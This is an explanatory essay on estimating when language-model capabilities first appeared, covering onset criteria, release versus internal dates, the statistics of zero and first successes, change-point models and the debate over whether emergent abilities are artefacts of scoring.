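# Dating when a language-model capability first appeared, from tests of older and newer models

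## What it means to date a capability

Dating a language-model capability means estimating when models first became able to do a particular task. Language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then produce text of their own, including answers to questions and working code. Developers release new models every few months, and a new one often completes tasks that its predecessors failed. Researchers usually date a capability by giving the same tasks to models of different ages and using the scores to find when models began to succeed. The estimate depends on how they define success, which models they test, and which of the several dates associated with each model they use.

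### Benchmarks, releases and families

A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that different models' scores are comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way. Its glossary defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter for dating because a model with a code editor and a generous computing budget may pass a test that it fails without them. A capability therefore belongs to a model together with its set-up.

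A release makes a trained model available to others. Some developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or give access only to selected partners. A model family is a line of successive models from one developer, usually sharing data and training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, for instance, presents GPT-4 as the latest member of the GPT family, after GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses "base model family" differently, to mean all the models that anyone has built on one starting model. It counts 143 models built on Mistral-7B-v0.3 alone, which share an ancestor but are not successive generations.

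The onset date of a capability is the release date of the first model that meets a stated criterion for having it. The frontier at a given date is the best performance that any model released by then has reached. The simplest estimate of the frontier is the running maximum, the highest score recorded by that date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

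### Why anyone wants the date

Safety rules at AI companies increasingly depend on what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. In these documents, developers specify the precautions they will take once their models reach certain capability thresholds, so noticing late that a model has reached a threshold delays the precautions.

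Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a threshold for AI that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. For earlier models, Anthropic relied on a suite of automated research tasks to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the prerequisites. Recent models pass, so the suite no longer offers evidence that a model falls short of the threshold. The first pass on such a test therefore dates the loss of that evidence, not necessarily the first time a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

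Forecasters use the dates when capabilities appeared to fit trends. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the testing organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave 170 tasks to models released between 2019 and 2025. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, perhaps faster since 2024. By extending this trend, they projected that the horizon would pass a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Changing the early dates would change the slope of the trend and therefore the forecast.

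A date also helps explain a capability, because a cause has to come before its effect, but a date alone doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic found that its models had been improving faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, and it wrote that the measurement did not on its own show why. The company argued from interviews with the people involved that the gains came from human research and not AI assistance, but it has not made the details of the advance public.

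### Two kinds of back-test

Researchers use "back-test" for two procedures that answer different questions. One is the re-run, in which older models are tested now, on the same task and under the same conditions as newer ones. Kwa and colleagues did this with models going back to GPT-2, from 2019. Most of their tasks were far too hard for models of that age, so they wrote 66 new ones to measure models from before 2023, each a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Re-runs can take few resources and still cover many models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers 205, grouped by year of release. It records the identifier and test date of every model accessed over the internet, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

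Dating a capability by re-running a test also requires deciding whose models to count. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested older and newer models on the same mechanics problems and plotted success against release date. Models with downloadable weights matched the best proprietary ones six to twelve months later, so dating this skill from downloadable models alone would place it that much later.

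The other procedure is the forecast back-test: fitting a forecasting method to early releases only and checking its predictions against later ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, contains a plain example. Its authors fitted the time-horizon trend to frontier models released before what they call the coding-agent break and compared the line with the models that METR measured afterwards. They add that such a check cannot validate the path still to come. A re-run yields data about old models, while a forecast back-test grades a method of prediction, and a researcher can do either without the other. (A further usage, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), concerns models that act as forecasters themselves and answer questions about events whose outcome is already known. It has no bearing on onset dates.)

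### What counts as having the capability

The following series is invented. Six models, A to F, each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| Invented model | Release | Tasks solved out of 100 | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| B | November 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| C | June 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| D | December 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| E | June 2025 | 31 | 31 |
| F | December 2025 | 58 | 58 |

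Under the loosest criterion, first success, the capability appeared with B in November 2023. This criterion suits cases where one success is already serious, such as a working attack on a computer network. But one success is weak evidence. B may have succeeded by luck or because the answer was in its training data, and C, seven months newer, solved nothing. More attempts also give a model more chances to succeed, so a more persistent tester will tend to find an earlier date. Kwa and colleagues, for example, ran each model about eight times on each task.

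A stricter rule dates a capability from the first score reliably above what a model without the ability would get. On some tests that baseline is the chance level, the score expected from guessing. One task in Kwa and colleagues' set is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A guesser would be right a quarter of the time, so a score of 25 out of 100 on questions of this kind is no evidence of knowledge. On programming tasks the chance level is near zero, because guessing almost never produces a working program. The difficulty there is the floor that every test has, a range of scores too low to distinguish a weak ability from none.

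*Staying on Task* (2026) shows a floor in real data. The study had seven models process 240 very long documents and counted a document as complete only if every required item in the output was correct. Four models completed none, and the other three completed 2, 11 and 41. The average document required an output of about 61,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so there were many chances to make a mistake. A model that made one mistake per document would score zero, the same as a model that wrote nonsense.

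In the invented series, E scores well above any plausible floor. Significance tests are needed to decide whether D's four successes are enough, so this criterion gives either December 2024 or June 2025. Some researchers describe a jump like the one from D to E as an emergent ability, one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, while others attribute such jumps to the scoring rule.

The third possibility is the first score of 50%, which picks F, in December 2025. That is 25 months after first success, with the same models, the same tasks and the same scores. Half is a conventional line with a convenient place in the mathematics. Kwa and colleagues fit each model's results with the curve

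$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers estimated for each model. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer.

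Many users need a model that succeeds more than half the time. For them, the onset of a capability is the first dependable performance, often taken as 80% success. No model in the invented series reaches 80%, so the onset, if it comes, lies after December 2025. On the curve above, with natural logarithms, a model reaches 80% at a task length of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, so the flatter the curve, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At their doubling time of 207 days, that gap equals roughly 14 to 18 months, which is about how long success on a task of a given length would take to rise from 50% to 80% if the trend held. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task length from model performance instead of timing people, gives a smaller gap, with horizons of about 40 minutes at 80% and two hours at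 50%. With a doubling time of six months, that gap equals nine or ten months. Higher standards are even harder to date, and Kwa and colleagues judged their data too limited for a confident measurement at 95%.

"Models learned to do this in 2023" and "models learned to do this in 2025" can both be true of the same set of scores. The date depends on the criterion for having learned it, so neither claim means much unless that criterion is stated.

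### Releases give an interval

Even with a fixed criterion, the scores only narrow the date to a range. Under the 50% rule, E fails and F passes, so public models came to meet the standard sometime between June and December 2025. December is the onset date by definition, because F is the first model that qualifies. But nobody outside the developer tested anything in between, and a slightly weaker model released in September might also have passed.

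The width of the interval depends on how often strong models are released and how many of them the researchers test. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models spread over about six years, or roughly one every six months. A set like that cannot date an ability much more precisely than to within six months. Extra models narrow the interval only if they are near the frontier. If a small model had failed the 100 tasks in October 2025, that would have been little evidence about what the best models could do that month.

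### Release date and internal date

A model exists before the public sees it. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Such delays are common. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes developers using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

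Even a model's public date can be unclear. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a version release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months apart. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first publicly announced the model. OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest available substitutes, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' dates. If a substitute is better than the original was, this method dates its abilities too early. Some systems have no release date at all, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI dates to May 2026 and marks as "Unreleased".

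The internal date is also a range rather than a single day, because a model changes during training. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, and OpenAI's card compares an early version of GPT-4 with the launched version, which behaved differently after further tuning. An ability might be present in an early snapshot or arrive with the last round of tuning, and outsiders can seldom test the intermediate versions.

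The date that matters depends on the risk. For misuse by the public, it is the release date. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argues that several of the most serious risks start earlier, because an unannounced model can be stolen or misused by employees. METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. In the invented series, the gap between training and release could put the capability's first appearance outside the interval. If F's developer took as long to release it after training as OpenAI took with GPT-4, F finished training around May 2025, a month before the release of E. Every model the public could test in June 2025 would then have scored below 50%, while a model able to reach 50% may already have been running inside a laboratory.

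## Telling a first success from noise near zero

In the invented series, models A and C solved none of their 100 tasks. Either model may still have had the ability, because a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail all 100. The statistics of rare events show which success rates a score of zero rules out and how much evidence a first success provides.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose a model solves each task with probability $p$, independently of the other tasks. (If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, $p$ is the model's average success rate over the pool.) The model fails any one task with probability $1-p$, so it fails all $n$ of them with probability

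$$P(\text{no successes}) = (1-p)^n.$$

| True success rate | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | 300 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 4.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 90.5% | 74.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

A model with a 1% success rate would score zero on 100 tasks more than a third of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once, a tester needs 299 tasks, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is below 0.05. At a success rate of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same figures for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Of the eight public test suites in that study, seven have at least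 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, too few for the 0.1% rate.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the success rate. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 0 of 100 the limit is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, a score of zero would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation $3/n$ is the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical researchers first discussed it in 1975, and drug regulators require it for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method for counts of successes, usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and not 5% at one end. Its upper limit for 0 of 100 is 3.6%.

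A limit of 3% is different from an estimate of zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) shows that a run of failures can justify saying that $p$ is below some small number, but never that $p$ is zero. An estimate can also be low long before there is enough data to support it. A common way to avoid an estimate of exactly zero is to add half a success and half a failure to the results, which gives an estimate of 5% after nine straight failures. By Chang's rule for runs of failures, it takes 59 straight failures to rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

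The 3% limit also applies to one model at a time. A single limit that covers every zero in the series has to allow for six chances of being wrong. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the adjusted limit as $\ln(M/\alpha)/n$, where $M$ is the number of rates under study and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With six models and 100 tasks each, the limit for A and C rises to 4.8%. $M$ is 6 even though only two models scored zero, because Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the zeros that happened to turn up makes the limit too low.

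This kind of testing is impractical for very rare events, because ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million straight failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate such probabilities by splitting a rare event into a chain of more frequent steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. Some of the methods they compared search for inputs that trigger the event, and these often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The experiments covered small models and the probability of a single output token, so they don't show that this approach can date a model's ability to complete a long task.

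### Error bars that vanish

Many evaluation reports use error bars that fail when the observed score is zero. The usual 95% interval is the observed score $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. This interval assumes that the average of many results approximately follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. When $\hat p$ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

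The bootstrap has the same problem. It resamples the observed results at random, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between samples. If all 100 results are failures, every sample is also 100 failures, so the average never varies. Either method would give A's success rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found collapsed intervals of this kind on a real test of tool use with 20 questions. They also simulated 80,000 sets of results from known success rates, with between 3 and 100 questions in each set. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so it doesn't show how well the interval works near zero. For B's single success, the usual interval is −1% to 3%, which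 includes impossible values. For D's four successes, it is 0.2% to 7.8%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.1% to 9.9%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every success rate is equally likely. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary in practice. The choice hardly matters when there are no successes. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, the upper limits are 3.7% for Wilson and 3.6% for the other two.

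### Zeros without a denominator

Calculating any of these limits requires knowing $n$. A score of zero on 10 tasks is compatible with success rates up to 26%, and zero on 1,000 tasks with rates up to 0.3%. Published results often leave the number out. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact denominator. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one claim of a zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers. Three claims gave counts (0 of 10 attempts, 0 of 4 tasks and 0 of 13 challenges), four gave no denominator, and one developer had no qualifying document. If the four tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, 0 of 4 would leave an upper limit of 53%. A "0%" reported without counts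 could also be a small positive rate that was rounded down.

These reviews are too small and selective to show how common the omission is across the industry, but it also occurs outside safety testing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) checked claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. Of 16 eligible claims, the audit could not assess five numerically, four of them because the publication left out something essential, such as the sample size or the baseline.

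A zero can also come from a test that never ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automated software check that counted violations and passed whenever it found none, even if it had examined nothing. The paper distinguishes three kinds of zero: the check ran and found nothing, no input could have triggered it, or it did not run. A zero in a capability test could likewise mean that the model tried and failed, that the scoring program rejects even correct answers, or that the tasks crashed before reaching the model.

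A positive control helps to tell these apart. The tester runs a model known to have the ability through the same procedure and records how often it succeeds. F's 58 successes serve as the control for the invented series, because they show that the tasks run and that the scoring program can accept an answer. Kaur argues that a negative result has no definite weight without the control's success rate, and finds that developers almost never report one.

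### What one success proves

B solved one task in November 2023. If a wrong answer can never pass, this shows that a public model could do such a task by then. C's later zero does not change that, since a model with a 1% success rate scores zero on 100 tasks 37% of the time. For the same reason, A may have had the ability too. A verified first success therefore gives the latest date by which the ability had appeared, and a weaker form of it may be older.

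The single success is almost no evidence that B succeeds more often than A. If two equally able models attempt the same number of tasks and only one success occurs, either model is equally likely to have produced it. In Kaur's calculations, one harmful output in 520 attempts raises the odds that a model's rate of harmful output is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.54. But if the question is whether the model can produce such output at all, a reproduced case multiplies the odds by $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the procedure reports a case falsely. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, that factor is 1,000.

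The factor of 1,000 applies to a task that the tester picked in advance. Researchers who date capabilities usually search many tasks and many models for the first success. Suppose 20 models all lack the ability, each attempts 100 tasks, and a wrong answer passes with probability 0.1%. Each model has a 9.5% chance of scoring above zero, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%.$$

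The first-success rule would then give an onset date for an ability that no model has. About half the time, it would credit the ability to one of the first seven models. A success somewhere in this search is almost no evidence of ability, because even if a capable model were certain to produce one, it would multiply the odds of ability by only 1/0.86, or about 1.16.

When luck is the only likely cause of a false success, a second success on the same task restores most of the first one's value as evidence, because the same accident has only a 0.1% chance of happening twice. Rerunning the task doesn't help if the cause of the false success is still there, such as a flaw in the test program or an answer the model saw in training. In those cases, somebody has to read the output and check where the answer came from.

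To show with 95% confidence that a grader marks fewer than 0.1% of wrong answers as successes, an auditor needs 2,995 independent wrong answers, all of which the grader rejects. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates this number for software that detects AI-written text, but the same calculation applies to a grader. Variations on the same wrong answer would not count as independent cases.

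### When guessing earns points

A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will often score a few points above or below the 25 expected by chance. A score must reach 33 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that a guesser would do that well less than 5% of the time. If 20 models all guess, the chance that at least one reaches 33 is about 60%.

Guessing also hides weak abilities. Suppose a model knows the answer to 4% of the questions, about what D managed in the invented series, and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 4% plus a quarter of the remaining 96%, which comes to 28%. A test needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from pure guessing. On a programming test, where guesses almost never pass, a 4% success rate would show up within 100 tasks 98% of the time. A change of test format could therefore move an onset date by one or more releases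 with no change in the models. (Finer scoring can sometimes pick up weak abilities on either kind of test.)

### Whether D beats its predecessors

D solved four tasks in December 2024, and C had solved none. The ratio of D's success rate to C's is infinite, and its confidence interval is hard to report. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that medical researchers often wrongly conclude from such results that their sample was too small to support an inference. A moderate number of events in one group and none in the other can be clear evidence of a difference.

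Fisher's exact test measures how strong that evidence is. It takes the total number of successes as given and works out how often chance would divide them so unevenly. C and D solved four tasks between them in 200 attempts. If the models were equally able, the probability that all four successes would fall to D is

$$\frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197} \approx 0.061.$$

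The split would have been just as uneven if all four successes had been C's, so the two-sided p-value counts both cases and is 0.12. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this value is below 0.05. With 100 attempts per model, five successes against none gives 0.059, just above the threshold, and six against none gives 0.029. Because both models attempted the same 100 tasks, a researcher could also use a test for paired results. That test gives 0.125 for four against none, and again six against none is significant but five against none is not.

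A non-significant difference between C and D is weak evidence that D has no advantage. Even if D's true success rate is 4% and C's is zero, D has only a 21% chance of reaching the six successes in 100 tasks needed for significance. With 200 tasks each, the chance of a significant result would be about 80%.

If A, B and C all have the same low success rate, a researcher can get more information by pooling them and comparing D's 4 of 100 with their 1 of 300. This gives a p-value of 0.015, which would make D the onset. But a researcher looking for an onset would run a similar test at every release, comparing each model from B to F with all its predecessors. Each of these five tests could give a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. D's p-value becomes 0.075, and the onset moves to E, whose jump from 4 to 31 would happen by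 chance less than once in a million comparisons.

The choice of correction can also change the onset date, so a researcher who chooses it after seeing the scores can more or less choose the date. Holm's method gives the same overall protection against false alarms, but it starts with the smallest p-value and uses a smaller multiplier for each one after it. E and F have by far the smallest p-values, so D comes third and its multiplier is three. D's corrected p-value is then 0.045, which moves the onset back to December 2024.

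All of these tests compare D with other models, but a researcher who has already established the false-success rate can compare D with that instead. If wrong answers pass 0.1% of the time, a model without the ability would score four or more out of 100 about four times in a million. D's score is therefore strong evidence that it could do some of the tasks, even though the direct comparison doesn't show that it was better than C. I would give this test the most weight when the criterion is a score above what a model without the ability could get, because C might have had a weak form of the ability too.

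### Many attempts at the same task

The calculations so far assume that every attempt is independent. Repeated attempts at one task usually aren't, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Eight attempts per task, as in Kwa and colleagues' study, would make 800 attempts on 100 tasks. How much 800 failures prove depends on whether the model's successes would be spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. A model with an average success rate of 1% will fail all 800 attempts only 0.03% of the time if it has a 1% chance on every attempt at every task. If it instead always solves 1% of such tasks and never solves the rest, it will fail all 800 attempts 37% of the time, just as it would with one attempt per task.

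Statisticians summarise this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With eight attempts and a correlation of 0.5, 800 attempts are worth about 178 independent ones. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final interval. A set of results that are all zero contains no information about $\rho$, so the tester has to estimate it from a model that sometimes succeeds. The adjustment that evaluators commonly make to standard errors is not a safe substitute on small tests, where Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals with the wrong coverage.

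Correlation between attempts can also make a first success weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose D's 100 attempts were four attempts at each of 25 tasks, and all four successes came from the same task. D would then have solved one task of 25 and C none, which is too little to show a difference.

Published results do not always make clear what is being counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of prompts affected. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts affected, but they cannot calculate the share of responses that were worse than the refusal.

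A tester who stops at the first success cannot use a confidence interval designed for a fixed number of attempts. Chang recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. They are wider than ordinary intervals, but the tester can check the results along the way.

### A probability for each onset date

Significance tests force a choice between D and E. A change-point model instead gives each candidate date a probability. One simple version assumes that all models before the onset share a single low success rate, $q$, and that each model from the onset onwards has a rate of its own. For an onset at model $j$, the likelihood of the observed counts is

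$$L_j = \int_0^1 \prod_{i<j} \binom{n_i}{k_i} q^{k_i}(1-q)^{n_i-k_i}\,dq \;\times\; \prod_{i\ge j} \frac{1}{n_i+1},$$

where model $i$ solved $k_i$ of $n_i$ tasks. The first part measures how well one shared rate explains the models before the onset. The second part is simple because, if every success rate is equally likely beforehand, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely too. Dividing each $L_j$ by the sum of them all gives the probabilities, provided that the candidate dates were equally plausible to begin with.

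| Candidate onset | Any shared rate equally likely | Shared rate expected to be about 1% | One constant rate after the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, November 2023 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C, June 2024 | 1% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| D, December 2024 | 48% | 66% | under 0.1% |
| E, June 2025 | 51% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| F, December 2025 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the basic version, D and E are almost equally likely. The second column of probabilities assumes that models without the ability seldom pass, using a Beta(1, 99) prior for $q$ with an average of 1%. This makes D's four successes look less like part of the background, and D becomes twice as likely as E. The last column uses a common textbook form of the model, with one constant rate before the change and another after it. Nearly all the probability then falls on E, because scores of 4, 31 and 58 cannot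 plausibly come from one rate. A constant rate after the change suits a machine that breaks down once and stays broken, but not models that keep improving, so the last column is a poor guide here.

Testing D on more tasks would help settle the date more than further work on the assumptions would. If D attempted another 100 tasks of the same kind and solved four of them, its probability in the basic version would rise from 48% to about 70%. If it solved none, the probability would fall to about 10%.

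## Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Between models D and E of the invented series, the score rises from 4 tasks to 31. That rise is too large to be luck, but the models may still have improved at a steady pace. Each task earns one point or nothing, so improvement may not show in the score until a model can complete whole tasks. Researchers have argued since 2022 over how many of the sudden gains in language models come from this kind of scoring.

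### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that only larger models have. It plots scores against scale, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. For an emergent ability, the curve stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Extrapolating the flat part would predict near-random scores at larger scales too, so Wei, Tay and colleagues hold that small models' scores cannot forecast such an ability.

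Arithmetic is one example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The version with 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) then scored much higher. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters.

The threshold is a model size, so it doesn't by itself give a date. Better training data can also lower it. The flat part of the curve is easy to misread. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

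### How steady progress turns into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact-match score |
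|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The model in each row gets one more token in ten right than the model in the row before. Exact match rises by less than three points in total over the first two improvements, and by 24 points over the last one. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score zero 91% of the time, so the curve would usually start at zero, as if the model had no ability at all.

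The steady gain per token follows from scaling laws, the regularity that a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls smoothly as the model grows. If the loss of a model with $N$ parameters is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ negative, then

$$p = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big), \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p^{k}$$

for an answer of $k$ tokens. Neither expression contains a break. A larger $k$ delays the rise of the exact-match curve, which then looks abrupt against a long flat stretch.

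Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, which affects the size of the distortion. If a model gets 70% of tokens right on ten-token answers, its exact-match score is about 3% if errors are independent, but 70% if it gets 70% of the answers entirely right and every token of the others wrong. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires examining the model's real outputs.

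The researchers tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, and every model then scored above chance even on exact match. The small models had seemed unable to do the arithmetic because the original test had too few questions.

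Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress even when answers are short. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. A model that gives the right option 24% and a rival 28% scores zero, while one that gives them 30% and 27% scores the full point. If the two remaining options share the rest equally, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, only falls from 0.77 to 0.66 (lower is better). LaMDA's jumps on BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. But even under the usual rule, the average score rises gradually if models start to get different questions right at different sizes.

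The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose abruptly.

### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-bench's developers proposed two numbers for telling sudden from steady improvement. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. Order the models by size, write their scores as $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let

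$$I = \operatorname{sign}\big(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\big)\,\big(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\big).$$

This is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Linearity and breakthroughness divide the gap by two different averages of the steps between neighbouring models:

$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

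One large step raises the mean of the squared steps much more than their median, so a sudden rise gives a high $B$ relative to $L$. The formulas work on any ordered series, including one ordered by release date. For models A to F, the steps are 1, −1, 4, 27 and 27, which add up to an overall rise of 58. The squared steps are 1, 1, 16, 729 and 729. Their mean is 295.2 and their median is 16, and the square roots of these are 17.2 and 4. Linearity ($L$) is therefore 58/17.2, or 3.4, and breakthroughness ($B$) is 58/4, or 14.5.

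| Series | Scores (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token answers, accuracy per token | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same answers, exact match | 0.1, 0.6, 2.8, 10.7, 34.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Invented models A to F | 0, 1, 0, 4, 31, 58 | 3.4 | 14.5 |
| A to F if D had solved one task | 0, 1, 0, 1, 31, 58 | 3.2 | 58.0 |

The first two rows describe the same five models, so the scoring rule accounts for the entire difference between them. The last two rows differ by three in the number of tasks D solves, which is about as much as chance could produce, yet breakthroughness quadruples. Breakthroughness has no finite value if more than half of the steps are exactly zero. A high value is a reason to inspect a curve, but it is weak evidence about what caused the curve's shape.

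Schaeffer and colleagues calculated breakthroughness across BIG-bench, calling it the "emergence score", and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. They also found that exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. That figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, because most jumps will occur under widely used metrics whatever causes them. Zhao and colleagues count the other 8% as abilities that remain emergent, but the figure shows only that these abilities appeared under other metrics. It does not show that any of them still jump under a continuous metric.

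Some jumps will also be accidents of a wide search. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, BIG-bench offers some 88,000 curves to inspect. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at around a million, which their own figures do not support.)

### Jumps that remain on finer measures

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought that the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps. Several jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward, and the probabilities did not show the model size at which the score would start to rise.

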